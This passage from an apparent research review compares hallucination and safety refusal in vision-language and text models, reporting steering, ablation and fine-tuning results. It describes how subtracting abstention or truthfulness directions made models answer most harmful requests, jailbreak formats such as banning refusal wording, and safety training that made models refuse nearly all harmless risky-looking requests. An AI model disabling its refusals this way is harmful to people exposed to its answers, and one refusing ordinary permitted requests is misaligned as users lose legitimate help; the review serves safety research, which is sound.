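They then calculated a direction in each layer as the average hidden state for abstentions minus the average for answers. They subtracted this direction while the model still had the cautious instruction. The table shows the results for two models.

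| Model and benchmark | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 44% → 33% | 34% → 39% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 40% → 30% | 33% → 45% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 36% → 10% | 55% → 85% | 9% → 5% |

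After the intervention, Phi-3's correct answers on POPE rose by 30 points and its wrong ones fell, which supports the idea that a model can have the right answer and withhold it. Qwen3-VL's results do not support it, because correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, so the recovered answers were about as accurate as guesses. (The three figures after the intervention add up to 102%, more than rounding allows, so at least one is slightly off.) Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-VL got 88% of POPE's hardest questions right in the pathway study by Liu, Zhong and colleagues.

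The scoring may explain this. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any response containing a phrase such as "not visible" as an abstention. But when a POPE question is about a chair that isn't in the image, "not visible" is a correct "no". About half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. If Qwen3-VL gave this reply to nearly all of those and to a few questions about objects that were present, the scoring would produce roughly 56% abstentions and 41% correct answers. Subtracting the direction may then have turned many correct denials into false "yes" answers. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

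Gupta and Chakraborty also argue that the models could still see the answer when they abstained. For each layer, they compared the logit of the first word the model wrote when it had the original image and when it had a heavily blurred copy:

visual influence = logit with the original image − logit with the blurred image

The image still influenced the models when they abstained, so they had not stopped using it. But when a model abstains, its first word is something like "Not", and the image may be affecting the decision to abstain rather than supplying an answer. A better test would track the word the model gave under the ordinary instruction, such as "street". The paper's main text describes the influence as preserved throughout, but captions in the appendix describe it as weaker in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 when they abstain.

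### When the picture lacks the answer

A model should abstain when a question can't be answered from the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 such questions from the benchmark MoHoBench. Some had false premises, some needed context from outside the picture, and others were vague or subjective. The researchers placed different instructions before the question, and a language model judged whether each response declined to answer and why. The table shows the share of questions each model declined.

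| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Decline if the image lacks evidence | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Decline if the request should not be answered | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| Decline if harmful, otherwise answer normally | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

Without an instruction, all three models answered most of the questions. The third row is the most useful for the readiness account because its instruction doesn't mention evidence or add information about the picture. With that instruction, all three models still declined more than half of the questions, usually giving a reason such as missing evidence or a false premise. The models could evidently recognize many of these problems but answered by default.

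The fourth row tests whether making a model more cautious about harm also makes it decline more often when evidence is missing. It did not in Qwen2.5-VL. In InternVL3-8B, the share declined rose by 6 points when the instruction came before the question and hardly changed when it came after. InternVL3-2B declined 13 points more often, mostly without mentioning safety, which is some evidence for a common threshold in that model. But the instruction also asked for a brief explanation, which could itself have helped the model detect that evidence was missing. Because the instruction tells the model to answer harmless requests normally, the test is also hard for the common-threshold account to pass.

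The position of an instruction also mattered. When the instruction about evidence came after the question instead of before it, the share of questions declined fell by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and rose by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL. The image and question were the same, so a difference in perception is unlikely to explain these changes.

Further training had much larger effects. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, models declined between 88% and 95% of questions without being instructed to. But with this method and another, ORPO, up to a third of one model's responses contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, so the model had learned to phrase a refusal more reliably than to withhold an answer.

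Suresh and colleagues also steered the models along the average difference between questions they had declined and questions they had answered. This made them decline more often under every instruction, by 1 to 15 points. In the two conditions with controls, the increase was 5 to 12 points larger than with a random direction or one calculated from shuffled labels. Most of the new refusals in most conditions cited missing evidence, and very few cited safety. The study didn't include harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same direction would affect them.

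Neither the retrained nor the steered models declined any simple request to describe an image. That rules out blanket refusal, but such requests are an easy test. Gupta and Chakraborty's cautious models mostly failed on specific questions, such as where the bus was. A harder control would include answerable questions like that.

### Tone and pressure

If readiness to answer causes hallucination, pressuring a model to answer should make it hallucinate more. Hong, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Tone Matters* (2026) with 600 synthetic images that each lacked the detail the prompts asked about, such as a name badge with illegible text or a clock without a readable time. Three models received five prompts per image. For the badge, the mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, the second asked the model to attempt a transcription, and the strongest demanded the name "without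 refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Hallucination rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. But this step doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the first prompt calls for "yes" or "no" and the second calls for a transcription. A model that always outputs "no" to the first prompt can't produce an invented name there. After that, the rates rose and fell, dropping at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

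One response suggests why the strongest prompt can reduce hallucination. A model that had invented readings of a badge under weaker prompts refused the strongest one because revealing the name might compromise privacy and security. This refusal is scored as a success, although the model had not acknowledged that the name was illegible. A forceful demand may raise the threshold T while its hostile wording also raises p, so hallucination could rise or fall overall.

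*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 800 images and nine open models. From the mildest to the strongest prompt, the hallucination rate rose from 21.4% to 37.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B, from 23.1% to 41.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.6% to 63.8% in DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6%. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to a peak of 13.5% at the third prompt level, then fell to 0.1% at the fifth.

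The exact rates are uncertain. Gemma-4's reported average over the five levels is 2.05%, but those three rates alone would bring it to at least 3.0%. The text and the summary table also give different averages for InternVL2.5 (3.4% and 14.4%) and DeepSeek-VL (61.8% and 52.2%).

Some of the prompts also changed the task. For images with a missing object, the strongest prompt told the model to mark the object as present unless it was completely certain that the object was absent. A model could give that answer just by following the instruction, so the answer would reveal little about what the model detected in the image. Invented details are more convincing evidence of hallucination. At the fourth level, one model reported a microphone in the lower left corner of an image that had none.

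The two studies show that the form of a request can make many models invent details, but not that more pressure always does so. Neither tested harmful requests. The closest evidence on safety comes from Shayegani and colleagues, who found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the answer had to be a location on the image, partly because that format left no obvious place for a refusal. Park and colleagues found that instructing LLaVA-1.5 to refuse unsafe requests made it refuse safe ones more often too. Both results match the account's predictions, but they come from different models and tests, so they can't show that the two failures change together.

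### Abstention and refusal inside text models

A more direct test would compare the direction for abstention with the direction for refusing harmful requests in the same model. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a vision-language model, but several studies have made it in text-only models. They build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which showed that refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in the model's activations.

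Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, calculated an abstention direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and removed each to see how it affected the other behaviour. Abstention and refusal did not depend on the same dominant direction. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, then tested whether the two were independent. They calculated an abstention direction from harmless questions that were unanswerable because evidence was missing, the mathematics was unsolvable or the premise was false. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68.

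The two directions produced different kinds of response. Llama normally answered when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Adding the abstention direction made it reply that there was no record of such a person, while adding the refusal direction made it reply that it couldn't provide information on that.

Subtracting the abstention direction nevertheless made the models answer between 72% and 100% of a set of 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused. The share of responses judged harmful, which had been at most 3%, rose to 84% in Llama, 36% in Qwen and 94% in Gemma. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 6% or less. In Llama and Gemma, subtracting the abstention direction prevented more refusals than subtracting the refusal direction itself.

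The overlap between the directions doesn't fully explain the effect. Lim and colleagues removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the test. The effect became much weaker in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama still answered 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 88% before. The added vector was very large in Llama and Qwen, at 65% of the length of a typical hidden state, so it could have disrupted refusals in ways that don't occur in normal use. The control was also limited to one random direction per model.

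Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide evidence for the reverse effect, that weakening refusal of harmful requests can cause hallucination. They used pairs of questions that differed in only one part, such as who wrote a real novel and who wrote a fictional one, which makes it less likely that a direction reflects a difference in topic. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the direction for harmful requests also reduced abstention on questions about fictional people and works. In one case, the model had said that it didn't recall a film character, but after the intervention it named an actress who doesn't exist.

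The cosine similarity between these two directions was only 0.19 at the layers where each worked best, but that is still far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a model of this size. This overlap can matter in practice because subtracting 16 units along one direction changes the hidden state by about 3 units (16 × 0.19) along the other, and Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from small interventions. A low similarity therefore does not mean that two behaviours are independent. Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions reduced abstention on questions about fictional subjects but barely affected refusals of harmful requests.

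In a third study, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap. They built 213 sets of four requests with the same topic and format. Each set had one request for something unknowable, one for something harmful or private, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. But many of the unknowable requests may also have seemed sensitive, such as one for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. A model could decline that request for privacy reasons as well as for lack of knowledge, which would make the two directions look more alike.

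Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of request and tested them on the other. Probes trained on harmful requests and their answerable versions were 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge requests. Probes trained on the knowledge requests were only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful requests and their answerable versions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline forms first and the reason for it forms in later layers.

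*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance. Their directions differed, but adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

These results support a modified readiness account for text models. Declining for lack of knowledge and declining because of harm involve different signals, but they share a component that affects whether the model answers at all. The experiments don't establish whether this component causes ordinary failures, because pushing a model along a direction can produce both failures even if neither normally arises that way.

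### The missing vision-language experiment

The same comparison would be fairly easy to run in a model such as Qwen3-VL-8B. One could show the model photographs of access cards and ask for the name on each card, with the name legible in one version and blurred in the other. The average difference between the hidden states for the two versions would give an abstention direction. With the legible versions, one could then ask either how to forge the card or how to design a similar one for a school club, and the average difference between those hidden states would give a harm-refusal direction. Both comparisons would need many other objects and requests so that neither direction reflects something specific to access cards.

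After measuring the cosine similarity, one would subtract each direction at several strengths while the model handled both kinds of request. If there is a common component, subtracting the abstention direction should make the model help with forgery, and subtracting the harm-refusal direction should make it invent names for blurred cards. If the thresholds are separate, subtracting each direction should affect only its own failure. In either case, the model should still read the legible names correctly, and subtracting random directions of the same size should have little effect. Asking for names also avoids the problem seen with POPE, where steering can reduce hallucination by making a model say "no" more often.

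If the common component matters in normal use, it should also track the model's behaviour without steering. The model's activations should lie further towards answering along this component for blurred cards where it invents a name than for those where it abstains, and for forgery requests it answers than for those it refuses.

Zhang and colleagues found that blank images shift the refusal threshold. A simpler experiment would be to ask the same models, in text, who wrote certain novels that don't exist, with and without a blank image. If one threshold governs both behaviours, the models that refuse more with the blank image should also abstain more, and those that refuse less should invent more authors.

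## Does fixing one failure help or harm the other?

If one fault caused both hallucination and safety failures, repairing it should usually reduce both. Jin and colleagues' remedies appeared to do that. But Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making Meta's text-only model Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also made it answer many more harmful requests.

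One proposed explanation for why reducing hallucination can make a model less safe is that some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals. Weakening those heads would then reduce hallucination, but it would also reduce refusals.

### Truthfulness and refusal in a text model

Mahmoud and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person, that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They used wrong answers to these questions to train a small add-on to the model that could change a layer's output only along one direction. They used this direction as a steering vector for hallucination, so subtracting it should make the model more truthful. They tested the model at several steering strengths on held-out TruthfulQA questions and on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

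| Strength of steering towards truthful answers | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards false answers) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model gained 1.2 points of accuracy and lost very little safety. Between 2 and 4, accuracy rose by another 7.4 points, while attack success on AdvBench rose by 66.5 points. The serious loss of safety came only with strong steering, which may also have disturbed the model in other ways, since some of the harmful answers start with broken phrases like "I'm't excited". But ITI and TruthX, two published methods for improving truthfulness, also raised attack success in this model, so the effect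 isn't limited to one vector.

It is less clear that the steered model hallucinated less in general. Mahmoud and colleagues' definition of truthfulness includes not withholding harmless information, so a model that refuses less can count as more truthful. Their example of a truthful answer gives crime rates for different groups, including 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 people. The repeated digits suggest the model made up these rates.

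### Do the same heads support both?

To find the heads involved, Mahmoud and colleagues silenced one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

influence on an answer = log P(answer) − log P(answer with the head silenced)

C = influence on the wrong answer − influence on the right answer

Suppose silencing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and raises that of the right answer by 0.1. The influences are 0.5 and −0.1, so C is 0.6, which means the head supported the wrong answer. C was calculated for 800 TruthfulQA questions, each with two options, A and B. For refusal, it was calculated for 157 harmful requests, where the two options were a refusal and a harmful answer.

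The paper describes the overlap between the two sets of heads as "notable" but doesn't give a count or estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. If each set contained 143 heads, we would expect about 20 to be shared by chance (143 × 143 / 1,024). If each contained half of all the heads, we would expect 256. Both tests also required the model to choose between A and B, so a head that helps with multiple-choice questions in general could appear in both sets. Testing a third set of questions unrelated to truthfulness or harm, such as simple arithmetic, in the same format would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

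Mahmoud and colleagues then disabled the top 20 shared heads, and attack success rose. This is evidence that the heads matter for refusal, but they did not compare the result with disabling 20 random heads, and they tested only harmful requests. If the shared heads cause both behaviours, disabling them should also raise TruthfulQA accuracy.

### Separating the two signals

A single head can carry several signals, so two failures can involve the same heads without sharing a signal. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They identified the features most important for refusing 200 harmful requests and those most important for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. They then kept only the refusal features that were not also among the wrong-answer features.

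To protect refusal while they trained the model on commonsense questions, they removed the part of each training update that lay along these refusal features.

Ordinary training of the same kind raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%. Training that protected the refusal features lowered it to 0.6%, while protecting random features raised it to 3.1%. The differences were much larger when a tenth of the training data was harmful, with attack success at 55.2% after ordinary training, 40.0% with random features protected and 4.0% with the refusal features protected. On the harmless data, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also rose slightly with the refusal features protected, from 34.8 to 36.5.

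So a model can become more truthful without becoming less safe. But Mahmoud and colleagues applied the remedy to commonsense training, not to the truthfulness steering that caused most of the loss of safety. They also didn't report whether the protected model refused more harmless requests.

None of this involved images. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly misconceptions the model could have learned from text, whereas describing a bench that isn't there is an error about a picture. A closer test would be to silence the heads that Jiang and colleagues found to drive hallucination in Qwen3-VL-8B and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. The control would be to silence the same number of random heads.

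### Steering for unrelated goals can also weaken refusal

Steering for other goals often affects refusal too, which makes a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal less informative. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three text models to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Their vector was the average difference between hidden states for requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but also raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

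Bad formatting and refusal probably don't have a common cause. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where a model usually starts to either refuse or comply. An answer that starts with a curly bracket can't also start with an apology, and the model tends to continue the way it began. The broken openings in Mahmoud and colleagues' examples could have a similar origin, since "I'm't excited" begins like "I'm sorry" but continues differently.

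Some steering vectors weaken a model's safety more than others, and a few make it safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for nine behaviours, including hallucination, flattery and openness, in six text models. Without any attack, steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 points. When the prompt also told the model to begin with an agreeable sentence or banned the usual wording of refusals, the change ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall.

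The vectors raised attack success when they pointed away from the refusal direction and lowered it when they pointed towards it. With the agreeable-opening attack, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relation under this attack but a clear one in the other two conditions. In Qwen2.5-14B, a vector with 0.1 lower similarity raised attack success by about 18 points more per unit of steering strength.

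In the Qwen models, refusals of harmless requests also became rarer with a vector for self-awareness, which pointed away from the refusal direction, and more common with a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed towards it. Both results look like a shift in the refusal threshold.

### How much of the damage can one remove?

Li and colleagues found that removing the part of a steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in most cases. In Qwen2.5-14B under the agreeable-opening attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. This suggests that overlap with the refusal direction does not cause all the damage. Vectors that overlap with this direction may also overlap with other directions that affect refusal, which would explain how the correlations can be high while the reductions are small.

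Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used training to find the direction to remove instead of calculating it in advance. Removing this direction is meant to restore the model's usual refusals. Their method, CAST, also requires that the vector keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests. They tested it on vectors for three traits (self-awareness, power-seeking and acceptance of correction) with seven kinds of prompt, from plain requests to automated attacks. The table gives average attack success.

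| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Direction found by CAST removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

CAST removed 93% of the increase in Llama and over 100% in the two Qwen models. On average, the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect. The refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered model's. In a test on Llama without the constraints, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed.

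For these traits, most of the loss in safety was separate from the vector's intended effect. Applying CAST to Mahmoud and colleagues' truthfulness vector would help show whether the same is true there. If TruthfulQA accuracy stayed near 26% while attack success returned to about 1%, the trade-off would be a removable side effect. If every repair that restored refusal also erased the accuracy gain, the case for shared components would be much stronger.

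The trade-off in Llama-3-8B is so far weak evidence of a shared cause. Stronger evidence would require showing that steering for truthfulness weakens refusal more than steering for an unrelated goal does, when both vectors disturb the model's ordinary output by a similar amount. A random vector is a useful control, but it isn't enough, because a vector for a useful goal such as JSON output can overlap with refusal by accident. Random vectors had little effect on refusals in several of the vision-language experiments.

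### Vision-language models trained against hallucination

In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how hallucination remedies affect safety in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and how safety remedies affect its truthfulness. They used MultiTrust-X, their own benchmark of 32 tasks.

The hallucination remedies were VCD and RLAIF-V, which trains a model on answers that another AI system has compared. Of the four safety remedies, VLGuard trains the model on about 2,000 unsafe examples, mostly paired with refusals, and SPA-VL trains it on more than 90,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The other two, ECSO and ETA, try to detect and correct harmful answers as the model runs. The comparison also included two replacement vision encoders, FARECLIP and SimCLIP, built to withstand deliberately altered images. All scores in the table run from 0 to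 100, and higher is better.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Perception and reasoning | Resistance to misleading inputs | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.1 | 48.4 | 37.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 38.4 | 56.4 |
| VCD | 52.6 | 39.8 | 28.5 |
| FARECLIP encoder | 45.6 | 35.3 | 45.4 |
| SimCLIP encoder | 45.3 | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| VLGuard | 48.0 | 38.8 | 97.6 |
| SPA-VL | 48.1 | 40.3 | 91.8 |
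| ECSO | 51.9 | 38.4 | 59.2 |
| ETA | 51.1 | 39.0 | 74.1 |

The first row is probably not a fair baseline. Resistance to misleading inputs fell by 8 to 13 points under every method, including ECSO and ETA, which should rarely affect a harmless question. In a separate comparison on one of the tasks in that column, which uses visually confusing pictures, both methods scored slightly higher than unmodified LLaVA (61.2 and 61.4 versus 60.0).

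The jailbreak scores have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that unmodified LLaVA scored 56.9, 22.4 and 6.3 on the three jailbreak tasks. These scores average 28.5, not 37.4. Averaging the three tasks reproduces the scores for ECSO and ETA exactly, so 28.5 is the better baseline.

With that baseline, VCD had no effect on resistance to jailbreaks, although Jin and colleagues reported a large improvement with VCD on the same family of models. RLAIF-V nearly doubled the jailbreak-resistance score, from 28.5 to 56.4. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the hallucination remedies did not significantly improve resistance to harmful content, which fits the VCD result but is hard to reconcile with RLAIF-V's jailbreak score.

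The gain from RLAIF-V is the best sign in this study that fixing hallucination can help with safety. RLAIF-V also raised LLaVA's score on basic tasks, such as recognizing objects and judging whether they are present, from 66.9 to 74.6. But its combined score for perception and reasoning was lower than VCD's, so it didn't improve every visual ability. LLaVA's score for protecting private information rose from 26.8 to 64.8, but a model can raise that score by declining to answer, so RLAIF-V may have made LLaVA more cautious in general. A matching set of harmless requests that sound risky would have tested this, but MultiTrust-X doesn't include one.

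The results also differ in direction from those in the text model, where steering for truthfulness weakened refusal. One fix improves safety, another leaves it unchanged and a third damages it, which a shared fault would not obviously explain. The differences are easier to understand if each fix has its own side effect on the refusal threshold.

The replacement encoders provide a test of whether weak grounding causes safety failures. Zhang and colleagues report that these encoders pass on less visual detail, and the versions of LLaVA that used them had the lowest scores for perception and reasoning. Yet these versions were harder to jailbreak, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor perception caused the safety failures. Their resistance rose from 28.5 to 45.4 with FARECLIP and to 34.6 with SimCLIP. This may be partly because some of the jailbreaks depend on altered images or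 on text printed in an image, which an encoder that passes on less detail could lose. We can learn little from these cases about hazards in ordinary photographs, where a model needs to detect the danger.

Across the 30 models in the benchmark, truthfulness was correlated with avoiding toxic language and with recognizing private information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that all three depend on accurate perception. Most other pairs of scores were only weakly correlated.

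### What safety training does to perception

VLGuard greatly reduced jailbreaks in LLaVA, so it should also have reduced hallucination if the two failures had a common cause. Zhang and colleagues varied how much ordinary instruction data they mixed into the training, which helps isolate the effect of that data.

| Training data | Advanced reasoning about images | Visually confusing images | Resistance to jailbreaks that use images |
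|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 61.3 | 60.0 | 22.4 |
| Safety data only | 50.8 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Safety data and 5,000 ordinary examples | 57.6 | 58.7 | 99.6 |
| Safety data and 15,000 ordinary examples | 58.0 | 59.4 | 99.8 |

The first 5,000 ordinary examples restored most of the lost visual ability and barely reduced safety. The visual loss therefore seems to come mainly from training on a narrow set of answers, rather than from refusal itself. However, safety was close to its maximum throughout, so small declines could have gone undetected.

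The basic tasks are closer to a hallucination test, because they include questions about whether an object is present. Training LLaVA on safety data alone raised its resistance to jailbreaks from very low to nearly perfect, while its basic score barely changed, from 66.9 to 66.1. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same safety examples so that each answer explained its reasoning, the basic score was 70.0 and resistance to jailbreaks stayed above 98 on all three tasks. SPA-VL's training on comparisons also raised the basic score, to 73.0, but lowered the advanced reasoning score to 52.9.

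Safety training thus has no consistent effect on truthfulness. The content of the training examples and the way their answers are written matter at least as much as whether the training teaches the model to refuse.

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in one newer model. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 51.5% on MMStar, a general single-image test, and from 62.9% to 45.8% on questions about several images. Many of the wrong responses began with "I'm sorry", so at least some of the loss came from refusals rather than poorer perception. InternVL2.5-8B lost only one to two points on each test.

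Ding and colleagues also rewrote the answers to VLGuard's unsafe examples, adding an analysis of the danger before each response. After training on these answers, Qwen2-VL scored 57.5% on MMStar and 61.8% on questions about several images, close to its original results. Training on text alone did less harm to general ability, about one point on average, but it protected less well against FigStep attacks, which succeeded against Qwen2-VL 58.5% of the time before training, 18.8% after text-only training and never after VLGuard training.

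### More refusals, but not better discrimination

The same study shows why a falling attack success rate can be misleading. On MSSBench, where the picture decides whether a request is safe, VLGuard training raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on unsafe situations from 5.0% to 62.1% but lowered its accuracy on safe ones from 99.2% to 64.4%.

Signal detection separates these two changes. Treating the errors in safe situations as false alarms, the separation d′ can be calculated from Ding and colleagues' figures:

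before: z(5.0%) − z(0.8%) = −1.65 + 2.42 ≈ 0.8

after: z(62.1%) − z(35.6%) = 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.7

The model was no better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. In InternVL2.5-8B, d′ fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. The version of VLGuard with reasoning in its answers gave a d′ of 0.6 in Qwen2-VL and 0.8 in InternVL, with far fewer false alarms and correct warnings. The values before training are imprecise because they depend on very few errors. Still, training mainly moved the threshold for warning in all four cases.

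This fits the tests with blank images. When Ding and colleagues gave the VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL the safe requests without a picture, it refused 17.6% of them, compared with 32.6% with the matching picture and 42.2% with a plain white one. Training on unsafe images seems to have made the model more likely to refuse whenever an image is present, much as a cautious instruction led other models to abstain from questions they could answer.

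VLGuard training can cause extreme over-refusal. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate from 21.0% to 95.0% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that can look risky. The rate for the 4B version rose from 27.0% to 98.3%. Shayegani and colleagues cite the 8B result.

The gain in safety was small by comparison. The 4B model's safety score on FigStep rose from 88.1 to 96.3. On SIUO, where the model must combine the text and image to recognize the danger, it rose only from 89.9 to 90.4, even though the model now refused almost every harmless request that looked risky.

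Rong and colleagues avoided this by training their model to label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe before it responded. Half of its reward depended on the labels and half on whether it then refused or helped as appropriate, so a model that refused a harmless request lost at least half the reward. After training, the 4B model refused 24.3% of the harmless MOSSBench items, slightly fewer than before, while its safety scores rose to 99.6 on FigStep and 93.9 on SIUO, which shows that better safety doesn't require a stricter threshold.

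In experiments by Shayegani and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B became much more likely to refuse without becoming visibly worse at locating objects. Their safety training raised refusals of benign MOSSBench items from 15.3% to 24.7%, and leaving out all safety data in question form, including the harmless examples, raised them to 55.0%. Accuracy at pointing to ordinary objects was unchanged after the full training, and the version that refused most did slightly better than the original model, at 68.2%. Pointing accuracy doesn't measure hallucination, though, because the object is usually there to be found. Running POPE on the same three versions would be a more direct test.

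### The crossed effects side by side

The table lists interventions with results for both hallucination and safety. Arrows go from the result without the intervention to the result with it. Where a study didn't measure hallucination directly, the third column gives its closest measure of truthfulness or perception.

| Study | Intervention and model | Hallucination or perception | Safety | Controls |
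|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Steering for truthfulness, Llama-3-8B (text only) | TruthfulQA accuracy 14.4% → 26.1% | AdvBench attack success 0.8% → 74.8% | Several strengths; no random or unrelated vector |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Commonsense training with refusal features protected, Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA score 34.8 → 36.5 | AdvBench attack success 0.8% → 0.6% | Random features; no count of false refusals |
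| Jin and colleagues | VCD, LLaVA-1.5 | HallusionBench 19.6% → 35.6% correct | FigStep attack success 82.2% → 30.6% | None for over-refusal or loss of ability |
| Zhang and colleagues | VCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Perception and reasoning 54.1 → 52.6 (baseline uncertain) | Jailbreak resistance 28.5 → 28.5 | Same benchmark for all methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Basic visual tasks 66.9 → 74.6 | Jailbreak resistance 28.5 → 56.4 | No risky-sounding harmless requests |
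| Zhang and colleagues | VLGuard data only, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Basic visual tasks 66.9 → 66.1 | Resistance to jailbreaks that use images 22.4 → 100.0 | Varied the amount of ordinary data and the style of answers |
| Ding and colleagues | VLGuard, Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar accuracy 58.5% → 51.5% | FigStep attack success 58.5% → 0% | Safe requests with related, blank and no images |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Safety training, Qwen3-VL-8B | Pointing accuracy 65.5% → 65.4% | Refusals of harmful questions 78.0% → 92.9% | Benign requests; versions without parts of the data |
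| Wei and colleagues | Removing the jailbreak-related shift, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME score 1,754.9 → 1,750.3 | HADES attack success 84.9% → 11.4% | Random direction; no risky-sounding harmless requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Narrowing the modality gap, LLaVA-1.5-7B | HallusionBench score 28.0 → 27.9 | Unsafe answers 50.4% → 44.8% | Same training without the penalty |
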